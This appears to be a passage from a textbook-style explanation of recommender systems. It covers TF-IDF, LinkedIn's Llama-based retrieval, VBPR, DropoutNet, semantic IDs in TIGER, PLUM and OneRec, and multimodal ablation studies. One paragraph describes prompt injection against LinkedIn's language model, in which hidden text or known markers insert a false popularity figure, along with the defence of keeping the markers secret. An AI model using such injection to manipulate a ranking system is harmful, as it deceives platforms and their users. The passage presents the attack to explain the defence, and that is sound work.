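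The simplest user profile is the average of the items a person liked. User 3 watched A and D, so the profile has a value of 0.5 for each of their six keywords. The profile's cosine similarity is 0.47 with E, 0.24 with the pasta video and 0 with the chess lesson, so the program recommends E.

An average blurs separate interests, as does the single user embedding in a two-tower model. A new video with the same keywords as A would score only 0.71 with user 3's profile. The program could instead compare each new video with A and D separately and keep the higher score, which is 0.67 for E, but this takes longer for someone with thousands of liked items. *Connected Content Retriever* (Gupta, Beena and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise that the professional network LinkedIn has used. One of LinkedIn's models represents each member by three *medoids*, the most central examples of three groups,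 and compares every post with each of them.

Plain keyword matching has two further problems, which the textbook slides *Recommender Systems An Introduction* point out. Some words are more informative than others, and a long description is more likely to share words with a profile just because it contains more of them. The standard solution is *TF-IDF* (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which in its basic form gives word *t* in the description of item *i* the weight

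weight(*t*, *i*) = tf(*t*, *i*) × log(*N* / *n*ₜ).

Here tf(*t*, *i*) is the number of times word *t* occurs in the description of item *i*, *N* is the number of items in the catalogue, and *n*ₜ is the number of items whose descriptions contain the word. A word that occurs in every description gets a weight of 0, because log 1 = 0. The cosine corrects for long descriptions by dividing by the length of each item's vector of weights.

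In the example, "dough" occurs in three of the five descriptions and gets a weight of 0.51. "Bread" occurs in two and gets 0.92, and words that occur in only one get 1.61. The cosine of A and E falls from 0.67 to 0.30, and that of A and B falls from 0.33 to 0.06. Both fall because the words the videos don't share now have the highest weights. But E's score is now five times that of B, the pasta video, instead of twice, because sharing "bread" is stronger evidence than sharing "dough".

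TF-IDF still depends on people using the same words. If E's description had been "sourdough, loaf, starter", its cosine with A would be 0.

### Human annotation

A song's title reveals little about how the song sounds, so the analysts of Pandora's Music Genome Project listen to the recordings. They score each song on characteristics such as the gender of the lead vocalist and how distorted the electric guitar is, using about 150 characteristics for rock and pop, about 350 for rap and about 400 for jazz. All analysts use the same list, so two songs with similar guitars get similar scores even if their fans describe the sound differently.

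This method is accurate only about what is on the list, and someone has to listen to every song. That may be practical for a music service but not for a platform where people publish new posts every second. The film search engine Jinni automated part of the work. Film professionals designed its vocabulary, which covers properties such as mood, tone and plot, and software then assigned the terms to films using their metadata and reviews. But reviews are people's reactions to a film, so a description based on them isn't available until someone has seen the film.

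### Content encoders

A text encoder trained on a large collection of writing learns that "sourdough" and "bread" occur in similar contexts, so it can give the two bread videos similar embeddings even if their descriptions share no words. Image encoders can detect colours, shapes and objects, and audio encoders can detect rhythm and timbre. Yan observes in *Improving Recommendation Systems & Search in the Age of LLMs* that recommenders increasingly use language models and several media at once.

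Language models can also connect a short description to subjects it doesn't mention. PPC Land's *LinkedIn rebuilds its feed from scratch with LLMs and GPU powered ranking* (2026) gives LinkedIn's example of a new member, an electrical engineer whose profile mentions grid optimization. A language model can infer from the profile that the member is probably interested in small nuclear reactors, even before the member has clicked on anything.

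The drawback of this flexibility is that the coordinates of these embeddings have no labels. With a keyword system, we can trace the recommendation of E to the words "bread" and "dough", but an encoder gives us only a high cosine similarity.

### LinkedIn's text-based retrieval

LinkedIn used to rely on many separate systems to find posts by people outside a member's network, including collaborative filtering and lists of trending posts for each region and industry. According to PPC Land, LinkedIn announced in March 2026 that it had replaced them with a single system based on a language model. Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues (2026) describe this system in *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed Using Causal Language Models*. It is a two-tower model in which both towers use the same network, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters.

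The input to each tower is a text prompt. A post's prompt contains:

- its text and format, and the title of any article it links to
- the author's name, headline, job title, company and industry
- how often people have viewed and liked it

A member's prompt contains their profile, including their skills, education, jobs, location and languages, followed by the text of posts they have engaged with.

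This system uses Llama 3 to produce embeddings rather than text. It averages the network's internal outputs over the whole prompt to get an embedding of 3,072 numbers, then retrieves the posts whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity with the member's. A new post enters the index within a minute, before it has collected much behavioural data. Ramanujam and colleagues also trained the model so that the first part of each embedding can be used on its own. Keeping only the first 512 numbers hardly reduced accuracy and takes a sixth of the storage.

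The system takes only text as input, but some of that text describes behaviour, including how popular posts are. A language model processes a number like 12345 as arbitrary pieces of text, and when the prompts contained only raw counts, the cosine similarity between members and posts had almost no correlation with the posts' popularity (−0.004). The correlation rose to 0.116 after the team added popularity on a scale from 1 to 100.

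In the same comparison, the share of the right posts that the system found rose from 0.158 to 0.184. PPC Land attributes this gain to the new popularity figures. But the improved version also cut every post to its first 60 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the comparison can't show which change helped.

### Training on engagement

Ramanujam and colleagues trained the model on 5 million pairs of members and posts from LinkedIn's interaction log. A post counted as a positive example if the member reacted to it, commented on it, reposted it or spent a long time on it. The training penalty for each positive example has the same form as in YouTube's retrieval model, with cosines in place of dot products and a sample of other posts in place of the whole catalogue:

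penalty = −log [exp(*s*⁺/τ) / (exp(*s*⁺/τ) + Σ exp(*s*⁻/τ))],

where *s*⁺ is the cosine between the member and that post, the sum runs over the cosines *s*⁻ with other posts, and τ is a setting that controls how much small differences matter.

Most of the other posts come from the rest of the training batch and have little to do with the member. The team also included *hard negatives*, posts that LinkedIn had shown to the member without getting a reaction. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the member has a cosine of 0.6 with the post they liked, 0.5 with one they ignored and 0.1 with a random one. The penalty is 0.32 with all three posts but 0.007 without the ignored one, so the random post gives the model almost nothing to learn from. Adding two hard negatives per member improved the results by 3.6%.

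The researchers evaluated the system by how many of the posts that LinkedIn's final ranking model placed highest for a member were also in the retrieval system's top ten:

| Retrieval method | Share of top-ranked posts found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.070 |
| Llama 3 without training on LinkedIn data | 0.243 |
| Trained to predict engagement for one pair at a time | 0.394 |
| Trained with the penalty above | 0.424 |

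About half of the improvement over random choice came from Llama 3's general knowledge of language and the information in the prompts, and the rest came from training on engagement.

This training moves the embeddings of posts about baking and posts about chess closer together if many of the same people engage with both, as matrix factorization would. But editing a post's text also changes its embedding without any new interactions, which doesn't happen in matrix factorization.

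The cosine between two posts in such a system therefore combines similarity of meaning with similarity of audience. The same is true of the headline and photo encoders that Yuan and colleagues trained on clicks and purchases. The evaluation also favours this combination, because LinkedIn's ranking model predicts what members will do. An encoder that was better at recognizing related subjects could still score lower in the table.

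Ramanujam and colleagues then compared the system with the collection of older retrieval systems on LinkedIn's live feed, keeping the later ranking stages the same. The number of members who engaged with the feed each day rose by 0.2%, and revenue rose by 0.8%. The gains were larger among members with few connections, with interactions up 1.17% and revenue up 3.29%. This fits the idea that content helps most where there is little behaviour to learn from. But the test doesn't measure the value of text alone, because it compared one complete system with several others, and both sides used behaviour.

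### The Profile Relevance model

In November 2026 LinkedIn described Profile Relevance, another source of posts from outside a member's network. Profile Relevance puts a member's profile and posting history into a prompt and uses a language model to compute embeddings (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system*). LinkedIn evaluates how well each post fits the member's topic, location, job title, company, industry, seniority and education.

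These criteria are closer to what people usually mean by matching content than predicting clicks is. It matters a great deal whether LinkedIn also trained the model on such judgments or trained it on engagement, as it did with the Llama 3 system. MakhanaMornings' *LinkedIn's AI can find posts beyond your network* (2026), a summary of LinkedIn's explanation, gives neither the training signal nor a measured effect.

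It does report that Profile Relevance recommends a post only if someone who isn't connected to the author has already liked, commented on or shared it. The embeddings would allow LinkedIn to recommend a post that no one has seen, but the company also requires some evidence that strangers find it interesting. Another part of the system must therefore show the post to the first stranger who responds to it.

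### When a similar item is the wrong one

Matching content works best when people want more of the same, but they don't always. *PAIR* (2026) gives the example of a job seeker on LinkedIn, whose profile resembles those of other job seekers but who wants to hear from recruiters. A system can learn from behaviour that job seekers respond to recruiters, but it can't learn this just by comparing profiles.

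Cosine similarity can also hide an important mismatch. *Efficient GPU Retrieval for Semantic Search* (Borisyuk, 2026) discusses this problem in LinkedIn's people search, using the example query "a fintech founder in Berlin who worked in payments." Someone who meets three of the four requirements perfectly but lives in Paris, and so scores 0 on location, would have an average score of 0.75. Someone who scores 0.7 on all four would have a lower average, although the search was for someone in Berlin.

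LinkedIn now divides each embedding into eight segments for different kinds of requirement. It combines the segments' scores with a rule based on the minimum and the median, so that one very good match can't make up for a failure elsewhere. In a randomized test of the new search system, the share of relevant people among the top ten results for exploratory searches rose from 63.7% to 79.0%. A language model rated the relevance, and a blinded human evaluation confirmed the improvement.

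People may also want to read a post because of who wrote it. A former colleague's new job can interest even a member who never reads about that industry. Gupta and colleagues found that engagement fell when LinkedIn used content embeddings to select posts from a member's network without data on the member's relationship with the author. In an offline test of their final model, removing the relationship data reduced accuracy by 7.86%, and removing the content data reduced it by 3.05%. Posts from a member's network make up over 70% of the feed, so LinkedIn's text-based retrieval of strangers' posts covers the smaller part.

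### Quality and near-duplicates

Like film metadata, keywords don't show whether a video is good. A good text encoder might detect clumsy writing, but it would detect a wrong oven temperature in a recipe only if it had learned a lot about baking.

Popularity can partly make up for this because it summarizes the reactions of people who have already seen an item. In *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) cut the number of inputs to LinkedIn's ranking model by about 80% but had to keep the popularity figures. Including them made the model 2.5% better at distinguishing posts that members would spend a long time on from those they wouldn't. But popularity is an imperfect measure of quality because it also depends on how often the platform has shown the post.

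Content matching also tends to fill a list with near-duplicates. If ten new videos all had E's keywords, each would score 0.67 with A, so they would take the first ten places and the pasta video would come eleventh. This is one way content-based recommendations can narrow what a person sees.

A common remedy is to choose recommendations one at a time and subtract from each candidate's score its similarity to those already on the list. After the program picks E, an identical video's score drops to 0.67 − 1 = −0.33, while the pasta video's drops to 0.33 − 0.33 = 0 and takes second place. Content embeddings are useful here because they can identify copies that have no viewers yet. LinkedIn also plans to show fewer "repetitive, click-driven posts", according to MediaPost's *LinkedIn Uses New AI Models To Rebuild Feed Algorithm*.

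### Descriptions written for the system

The people who upload items often write the descriptions, and they have a reason to attract viewers. If the maker of the chess lesson gave it the keywords "bread, dough, oven", the lesson's cosine with A would be 1, well above E's. A pure collaborative filter would ignore the false keywords, although people could still manipulate it with fake accounts. Pandora's analysts avoid the problem because they don't rely on what musicians write about their own songs.

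Encoders make simple keyword tricks less useful, but writers can still adapt their writing to the system. Trust Insights' *The Unofficial LinkedIn Algorithm Guide Q1 2026 Edition* (2026), a marketing guide, describes LinkedIn's retrieval and ranking stages and follows many of them with a section called "Now what?" Some of this adaptation may help readers. MakhanaMornings suggests that a maintenance specialist name the equipment and operating conditions in a post to make it more useful, but warns that this isn't proven to improve its ranking.

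Language models add the risk of *prompt injection*, where someone hides text in an item to change how the model processes it. LinkedIn's prompts use special markers to separate the parts of a post's description, and Ramanujam and colleagues keep the real markers secret to discourage such attacks. For example, someone who knew the markers might be able to insert a false popularity figure into the text of their post.

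## Combining content with behaviour

The simplest way to combine content with behaviour is to use content only for items that have no behavioural data yet. Pilászy and Tikk did this for films, using a table of weights to turn a new film's metadata into an estimate of the embedding its ratings would produce. Van den Oord, Dieleman and Schrauwen (2013) did the same for music, using audio, in *Deep content-based music recommendation*.

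### Predicting a song's factors from the recording

They first factorized the play counts of about a million listeners, using the method that Hu, Koren and Volinsky had developed for television. This gave each of 382,410 songs an embedding of 400 numbers. They then trained a neural network to predict these embeddings from the recordings. Its input was a spectrogram of three seconds of a song, which shows how strong each pitch is from moment to moment. Training minimized the squared difference between the network's prediction and the song's learned embedding. They averaged the predictions over each 29-second clip. To recommend a new song, the system uses the predicted embedding in place of one learned from plays.

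The test used 46,728 songs that the network had not trained on. The researchers measured the *AUC*, the probability that a song the listener played scores higher than one they didn't. Random guessing gives 0.50. The network reached 0.77, compared with 0.65 for a simpler method that ignored the order of the sounds. Embeddings learned from plays reached 0.96, but this is an upper limit and not a fair comparison, because the embeddings used plays of the songs that the test treats as new.

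No network could close this gap completely, because a recording doesn't show how famous the artist is. When songs were compared using listening data, the closest matches to "Hold On" by the Jonas Brothers were all by the Jonas Brothers or Miley Cyrus. When they were compared using predicted embeddings, the closest matches also included rock songs by New Found Glory and My Chemical Romance. Van den Oord and colleagues thought the matches from predicted embeddings were reasonable and a bit more varied.

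The method also leaves open how to handle a song with three plays. Its learned embedding is still unreliable, and its predicted embedding does not use the plays.

### Adding a content term to the score

A model can avoid this choice by using both signals for every item. He and McAuley (2015) did this with product photos in *VBPR*, which adds two terms to the matrix factorization score:

score = μ + *b*ᵤ + *b*ᵢ + *p*ᵤ · *q*ᵢ + *t*ᵤ · (*Wf*ᵢ) + *c* · *f*ᵢ.

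The first four terms are the overall average, the two biases and the dot product of the learned embeddings, as before. The list *f*ᵢ contains 4,096 numbers that an image network, already trained to recognize objects, computes from the product's photo. The matrix *W* reduces them to 10 numbers, and *t*ᵤ is the user's taste for each of those 10. The last term estimates how much people in general like the product's look. All products share *W* and *c*, so whatever the model learns from the sales of one floral dress also affects its scores for other floral dresses.

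Training uses triples of a user, a product *i* that the user bought or reviewed, and a product *j* that the user didn't. It adjusts the biases, the embeddings, *W* and *c* to score *i* above *j*. The table shows the AUC with 20 factors in total, half of them visual in VBPR. "Rare" products had fewer than five interactions in the training data. The photo-based method had used known links between products to learn which kinds of visual similarity matter, but it had no data on individual users.

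| | Matrix factorization | Photos | VBPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's clothing, all | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Women's clothing, rare | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Phones and accessories, all | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Phones and accessories, rare | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Second-hand clothing, all | 0.62 | not tested | 0.78 |
| Second-hand clothing, rare | 0.52 | not tested | 0.76 |

The photos helped most on Tradesy, a second-hand clothing site where each piece usually sells only once, so a collaborative filter has almost no data on it. They helped least with phones, presumably because people care less about how a phone looks.

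For rare phones and accessories, VBPR did worse than a method that used only photos, possibly because its behavioural terms were misleading. A product that nobody has bought can only be the *j* in a triple, so training can only push its own bias and embedding towards a lower score, whether or not anyone would like it.

### Hiding the behavioural input during training

A model that receives both signals may also learn to ignore the content. Volkovs, Yu and Poutanen (2017) show how this can happen in *DropoutNet*. Their system takes the embeddings from an existing matrix factorization, adds content features, and uses two neural networks to compute new embeddings for users and items. Training minimizes

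(*p*ᵤ · *q*ᵢ − *g*(*p*ᵤ, *x*ᵤ) · *h*(*q*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ))²,

where *p*ᵤ and *q*ᵢ are the old embeddings, *x*ᵤ and *x*ᵢ are the content features, and *g* and *h* are the networks. The new dot product should therefore equal the old one. The easiest solution is to copy the old embeddings and give the content a weight of zero, which makes the penalty zero but leaves the model with nothing to use for a new item.

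DropoutNet prevents this by replacing *q*ᵢ with zeros for a random selection of items, and *p*ᵤ for a random selection of users, while keeping the target the same. In the example log, the bread-baking video A had a factor of 0.66. The network can copy this factor when it receives it, but when the factor is hidden, the network has to produce a value close to 0.66 from A's keywords. It can then do the same for the new bread-baking video E.

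The researchers tested this on CiteULike, a site where people saved scientific articles, using the words of titles and abstracts as content. During training, they hid the behavioural input half the time. The table shows how many of the right articles were among the top 100 recommendations. The two columns aren't comparable, because the system chose from 16,980 articles in the first and 3,396 in the second.

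| | Known articles | New articles |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 59.2% | not possible |
| Factors predicted from text alone | 37.1% | 60.1% |
| DropoutNet | 59.3% | 63.6% |

The second row uses an adapted version of van den Oord and colleagues' method. It did well on new articles but badly on known ones, because it discarded the embeddings learned from behaviour. DropoutNet kept the accuracy of matrix factorization on known articles and was slightly better on new ones. Hiding the input 10% of the time improved accuracy on new articles by over 60% compared with never hiding it. Accuracy on known articles hardly changed until the researchers hid the input 70% of the time.

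For a song with three plays, DropoutNet uses the average of the three listeners' embeddings as the song's behavioural input until the next retraining. Its training prepares it for this by sometimes replacing the behavioural input with such an average instead of zeros.

DropoutNet's main weakness is that it is trained to reproduce another model's scores, so it also reproduces that model's mistakes. Doing better with new items can also mean doing worse with known ones. On job recommendations from XING, a professional network, the version that did best with new jobs found 41.2% of the right known jobs, compared with 42.6% for matrix factorization.

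### From an embedding to a semantic ID

VBPR and DropoutNet still need a separate learned embedding for every item. A model that uses semantic IDs, the short codes computed from content, instead learns an embedding for each part of a code.

Engineers usually compute the code by *residual quantization*. A content encoder first turns the item into a list of numbers. The system then finds the nearest entry in a *codebook*, a small set of reference lists, and records its index. It subtracts that entry from the item's list, compares the remainder with a second codebook, and so on.

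Suppose the encoder gives the bread-baking video A the embedding (0.9, 0.4), and the first codebook contains (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first entry is closer to the embedding, at a distance of 0.41 compared with 1.08, so the first part of the code is 1. Subtracting (1, 0) from the embedding leaves (−0.1, 0.4). The second codebook contains (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0). Its first entry is closer to the remainder, at a distance of 0.14 compared with 0.72, so the second part is also 1 and A's semantic ID is 1-1. Adding the two chosen entries gives (1, 0.5), which approximates A's embedding.

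With invented embeddings for the other videos, the same procedure gives:

| | Content embedding | First code | Remainder | Second code | Semantic ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bread-baking video | (0.9, 0.4) | 1 | (−0.1, 0.4) | 1 | 1-1 |
| B: pasta video | (1.3, 0.1) | 1 | (0.3, 0.1) | 2 | 1-2 |
| C: chess lesson | (0.1, 0.9) | 2 | (0.1, −0.1) | 2 | 2-2 |
| D: hit music video | (0.2, 1.4) | 2 | (0.2, 0.4) | 1 | 2-1 |
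| E: new bread-baking video | (0.8, 0.5) | 1 | (−0.2, 0.5) | 1 | 1-1 |

E gets the same code as A, although nobody has watched E yet. When someone watches A, training adjusts the embeddings for "first code 1" and "second code 1 after first code 1", and E uses both. Everything the model has learned about A therefore applies to E as soon as E is uploaded. Less of it would apply to a new video with the code 1-2, which shares only the first part of A's code, here standing for food. X's hashed IDs also make posts share embeddings, but chance determines which posts share them.

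The example also shows that codes can hide differences between items. The chess lesson and the hit have the same first code only because the first codebook has two entries. A and E are now identical to the model, even if one is much better. *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (Rajput, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) introduced semantic IDs to this kind of recommender. It adds a final number to tell such items apart, for example 1-1-0 and 1-1-1. This number has no meaning, so a new item inherits nothing through it.

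Real codebooks are larger, and a program learns them from the catalogue. Rajput and colleagues used three codebooks of 256 entries each, so 768 entries can distinguish up to 16.8 million combinations. They trained the codebooks as part of an autoencoder, with a penalty for failing to reconstruct the original embedding.

Semantic codes can also replace item IDs in older recommenders. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *MOTOR*, split each product's photo and text embeddings into segments and gave each segment a code. Replacing item IDs with these codes increased how often VBPR had the right product in its top ten from 3.67% to 5.95% for music products on Amazon. The codes needed only about 10–20% as many trainable parameters on the item side. Products in this dataset averaged about seven interactions each, which favours any method that lets items share what the model learns.

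### Generating the code of the next item

Rajput and colleagues used semantic IDs to build TIGER, a recommender that generates the code of the next item. TIGER turns a user's history into a sequence of codes, and a transformer predicts the next item's code one part at a time. For a code with two parts, the probability is

P(*c*₁, *c*₂ | history) = P(*c*₁ | history) × P(*c*₂ | history, *c*₁).

User 3 has watched A and D, so the input is 1-1, 2-1. Suppose the model gives the first code 1 a probability of 0.7, and after a 1 it gives the second code 2 a probability of 0.6. The pasta video's code, 1-2, then has a probability of 0.42, and 1-1 has 0.28. The system skips A, which user 3 has already watched, and recommends the pasta video first and then E. At each step it keeps only the most probable beginnings of codes, which is called *beam search*. This way it doesn't have to compute the probability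 of every possible code or, unlike a two-tower model, compare the user with every item.

The table shows how often the next product was among the top ten recommendations in three Amazon categories. The random-code version used the same kind of model but assigned each product a random code.

| | Beauty | Sports | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec, with item IDs | 6.05% | 3.50% | 6.75% |
| Random codes | 4.34% | 1.16% | 4.48% |
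| TIGER, with semantic IDs | 6.48% | 4.00% | 7.12% |

With random codes, the model did worse than SASRec, so generating codes was not an advantage in itself. The model outperformed SASRec only when the codes reflected the products' titles, prices, brands and categories.

A generated code may not belong to any item. TIGER's four-part codes can take about 4.3 billion values, while each dataset had only 10,000 to 20,000 products. Even so, only about 0.1–1.6% of the codes in its top ten were invalid, and the system can skip those.

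TIGER retrieves new products by matching their codes to only the first three parts of a generated code, since the last part of a new product's code is arbitrary. A setting limits how much of the list new products can fill. When Rajput and colleagues removed 5% of the test products from the training data and let new products fill up to 10% of the list, TIGER found more of the right ones than a search for the nearest text embeddings.

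### Why designers put co-consumption back into the codes

TIGER created its codes from content alone, but many later systems also use behaviour. *IDs That Mean Something* describes three ways to do this: quantizing embeddings learned from behaviour, fine-tuning the content encoder on behaviour, and training on pairs of items that the same people consumed. EAGER instead processes content and behaviour in separate streams, according to *From Interests to Semantic IDs* (2026). LETTER adds a penalty to TIGER's quantizer to encourage codes that reflect behaviour, according to *Pre-training Generative Recommender with Multi-Identifier Item Tokenization* (2025).

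YouTube's *PLUM* trains an encoder, which combines several embeddings of a video's content, to give similar representations to pairs of videos that often occur together in watch histories. In the example, A and B have two viewers in common. If training moved the pasta video's embedding from (1.3, 0.1) to (1.0, 0.4), its code would change from 1-2 to 1-1, the same as A's.

The reason *PLUM* gives is that content may not fully capture which videos viewers consider similar. A generative model could learn from watch histories that people who watch videos with one code tend to go on to videos with another, so videos with similar audiences don't strictly need similar codes. But a code can record only some of the differences between videos. Suppose two pasta recipes have nearly the same ingredients, but one is for parents of toddlers and the other for professional cooks. An encoder trained only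 on content might give both videos the same code, and the recommender would then have trouble learning that they have different viewers. Using co-consumption to train the encoder makes the code more likely to preserve such a difference, provided the text, sound or images reveal it.

*PLUM* uses behaviour to train the encoder but not as an input to it, so a new video can get a code from its content alone, before anyone has watched it. The codes also stay the same when a video's popularity changes. If the quantizer used behavioural embeddings as inputs, engineers would have to retrain it often, along with every model that relies on the codes.

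These designs suggest that content similarity is an imperfect guide to what people will watch next, which fits Yuan and colleagues' results for encoders not trained on the interaction log. But content still contributes a lot, since replacing TIGER's content-based codes with random ones cut its accuracy by between a third and 71%.

### PLUM on YouTube

In 2025 YouTube was using PLUM to retrieve long and short videos. Engineers add the parts of the semantic IDs to the vocabulary of its language model, then continue training the model on a mixture of watch histories and video descriptions, so that it learns to connect the IDs with titles, topics and transcripts. Finally, they train it to generate the IDs of videos that people clicked on, using more examples of clicks that score well on YouTube's measure of quality.

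The final model receives codes, text such as channel names, and numbers such as how much of each video the person watched. These inputs replace the large tables of item embeddings that YouTube's previous model used. Fewer than 5% of the codes it generates are invalid. *PLUM* reports substantially better retrieval than the previous model, but the comparison doesn't isolate the value of content, because the new model also has a pre-trained language model and 100 times as many parameters outside the embedding tables. Training still took a similar amount of compute, because the new model needed far fewer examples.

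### OneRec on Kuaishou

Kuaishou went further and used one generative model for both retrieval and ranking. According to *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the company computes a three-part code for each video from its caption, tags, speech, on-screen text, cover image and five frames. It trains the encoder on pairs of videos with similar audiences, some chosen with the Swing measure. A second training task, generating the video's caption, preserves information about the content.

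OneRec outputs semantic IDs, but its inputs also include the IDs of users and authors, and can include ordinary video IDs. It therefore combines content with behaviour in at least three places: the semantic IDs, the viewing histories and the embeddings of ordinary IDs.

In live tests, OneRec increased the time people spent in the main Kuaishou app by 0.54% and in a lighter version of the app by 1.24%. Most of this gain came from an additional model that chose among the generated videos. Without that model, the increases were only 0.01% and 0.06%, but OneRec still roughly matched a complex system of many models, and its operating costs were about a tenth as high. OneRec handled about a quarter of all requests.

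The first OneRec also increased the exposure of new videos. Its successor increased engagement of every kind, but views of new videos fell by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in the lighter one, according to *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025). A semantic ID lets a system recommend a video that nobody has watched, but doesn't guarantee that it will. The model can still recommend established videos instead if it predicts that people will watch them for longer.

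Kuaishou has since tested a system that updates the mapping from videos to codes while the recommender trains on new behaviour (*PIT*, 2026). In a 24-day live test, it did better than OneRec-V2 on every reported measure, including time spent in the app. Its codes follow current behaviour more closely but lose some of the stability that PLUM's designers wanted.

### X-Rec on TikTok

TikTok has tried a retrieval system with no semantic IDs in its inputs or outputs. *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) describes the system, which represents each video by an embedding of 128 numbers computed from several kinds of content. The system generates an embedding for the next video and then looks up the real videos closest to it.

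To do this, X-Rec first predicts which broad group the next video belongs to. It then starts from a random point and moves it in 30 steps towards a likely embedding for the next video. Repeating this from different random points gives several results, so one can end up near baking and another near chess. In one example, a user had watched videos about cars and cooking, and the next video was about cars. The closest of X-Rec's results had a cosine similarity of 0.94 with that video's embedding. A comparison model that computed five fixed embeddings for the user placed them between the two interests, and its best cosine similarity was 0.20.

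The main reason to avoid codes is that they lose information. When TikTok's engineers converted embeddings into four-part codes and back, the results were still very similar to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94. But when they trained X-Rec to predict these reconstructed embeddings, the share of tests in which the right video was among its 20 results fell by an average of 2.1 percentage points, from about 8–11%. Small errors matter because millions of videos may lie close together, and a slight shift can change which one is nearest. *From Interests to Semantic IDs* also cites research in which quantization substantially changed which items were close neighbours.

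With its original embeddings, X-Rec found the right video in 10.7% of tests. A version that generated codes found it in 10.1%, and a version with one fixed embedding per user found it in 7.0%. X-Rec also handled 3.5 times as many requests per second as the version with codes, which has to generate each code one part at a time.

TikTok added X-Rec as an extra source of candidates for one type of video. Across two launches, engagement with that type rose by 4.1%, but engagement across the platform rose by only 0.01%. These videos may be a small part of TikTok, or people may have watched more of them instead of other videos.

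## Tests of whether combined models use the content

The live tests at YouTube, Kuaishou and TikTok compared whole systems, so they can't show how much of the gain came from content. A hybrid has more parameters than a collaborative filter, and the extra parameters could improve its predictions even if the content were meaningless. A hybrid may also learn to ignore the content, which is why DropoutNet had to hide the behavioural input during training.

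### Replacing the content with meaningless vectors

To test whether a combined model uses the content of items, researchers can run an *ablation*, which removes or scrambles one of the model's inputs. They replace every item's content embedding with a vector that contains no information about the item, retrain the model and compare its accuracy with the original's. Both versions have the same number of parameters, so any difference in accuracy comes from the content or from chance.

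The replacement can be a constant or random noise. In the semantic ID example, the bread-baking video A had the content embedding (0.9, 0.4) and the new bread-baking video E had (0.8, 0.5). A constant would give every video the same vector, such as (1, 1). Noise might give A (−0.3, 1.1) and E (0.7, −0.8), which are no longer similar. But if A keeps its noise vector throughout training, the model can use that vector as a second item ID. This lets the model use its extra parameters to memorize facts about individual items, which it can't do with a constant.

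Swapping the content vectors in a finished model shows whether that model relies on content, while retraining it without content shows whether it could have done as well without it. The results can differ because embeddings learned from behaviour already contain some information about content, as *ID Embedding as Subtle Features of Content and Structure for Multimodal Recommendation* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) argues. For example, a model might connect two bread videos by their titles, but learn to connect them by their shared viewers if retrained without titles.

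### Fourteen models on Amazon products

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Multimodal Embeddings Truly Beneficial for Recommendation?*, retrained 14 recommenders with the item content replaced by constants or by noise. The content was product text and photos from Amazon data on baby products, clothing and sports equipment.

Most of the models became much less accurate, as measured by NDCG@10, a score that is higher when the right products are nearer the top of a list of ten. On baby products, replacing both text and photos lowered the score by 29.5% for the model FREEDOM, 31.7% for LGMRec and 43.0% for DRAGON. All three use graphs. FREEDOM, for example, links products with similar content and passes information along the links.

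Text mattered more than photos. Replacing only the text lowered FREEDOM's score by 28.0%, while replacing only the photos made little difference to most models. GRCN was one exception, and its score on clothing fell by 13.6% without photos. A newer image encoder didn't reliably help. It raised GRCN's score by 2–3% but lowered DRAGON's by 11.1% on baby products.

The importance of text may be specific to shopping, where a title usually states what the product is. In *Does Multimodality Improve Recommender Systems as Expected?*, Hongyu Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran similar ablations on 19 models. Of these, 17 did better with text alone than with images alone on baby products, but 11 did better with images alone on short videos.

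Three of Ye and colleagues' models hardly changed when noise replaced all the content. The table shows their Recall@10, the share of the right products that appeared in the top ten:

| | Baby products: real content | Baby products: noise | Clothing: real content | Clothing: noise | Sports: real content | Sports: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR | 4.02% | 4.17% | 2.78% | 2.61% | 5.47% | 5.43% |
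| BM3 | 5.17% | 5.33% | 3.75% | 3.71% | 6.03% | 5.75% |
| SLMRec | 4.92% | 4.85% | 4.22% | 4.09% | 6.63% | 6.42% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that these models don't use content effectively, but the test shows only that the models could do about as well without it.

The result weakens a common argument for hybrids, which is that VBPR predicts better than plain matrix factorization. On the same baby products, Hongyu Zhou and colleagues measured a Recall@10 of 4.23% for VBPR with its content terms and 3.86% without them. But in Ye and colleagues' test, VBPR reached 4.17% with noise, so much of its advantage may come from the extra parameters. The two teams ran their models separately, so this comparison is approximate.

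Even a constant that is the same for every product can affect the results. Ye and colleagues found that larger constants could restore the performance of a VBPR model that had been regularized too heavily, and they attribute this to the constant acting as a bias term. But such a constant adds the same amount to all of a user's scores, so it can't change their order. It probably helps indirectly, by changing the effect of regularization during training.

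### Embeddings from vision-language models

*Do Recommender Systems Really Leverage Multimodal Content?* (Pomo, Attimonelli and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on newer Amazon data about baby products, pet supplies and clothing. It compared real image embeddings with two kinds of noise, one with the same mean and variance as the real embeddings. VBPR, FREEDOM and a graph model called LATTICE did better with the real embeddings in all three categories. BM3 did slightly better with them on baby products and about the same on the other two.

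They then tried embeddings from two vision-language models, Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-vision, which can answer questions about images. The researchers gave each model a product photo and asked for five keywords. For a baby product, these were its category, age group, purpose, material and context of use. The model's internal state at the end of its answer served as the product's embedding. The table compares Qwen2-VL's embeddings with the usual combination of separate image and text embeddings, by the share of the right products in the top 20:

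| | Baby products: separate | Baby products: Qwen2-VL | Pets: separate | Pets: Qwen2-VL | Clothing: separate | Clothing: Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR | 7.55% | 7.69% | 9.23% | 9.34% | 3.94% | 4.06% |
| LATTICE | 7.45% | 7.41% | 9.02% | 9.03% | 3.91% | 4.05% |
| BM3 | 7.66% | 7.63% | 9.51% | 10.36% | 3.95% | 4.68% |
| FREEDOM | 7.81% | 7.78% | 9.47% | 9.12% | 4.22% | 4.13% |

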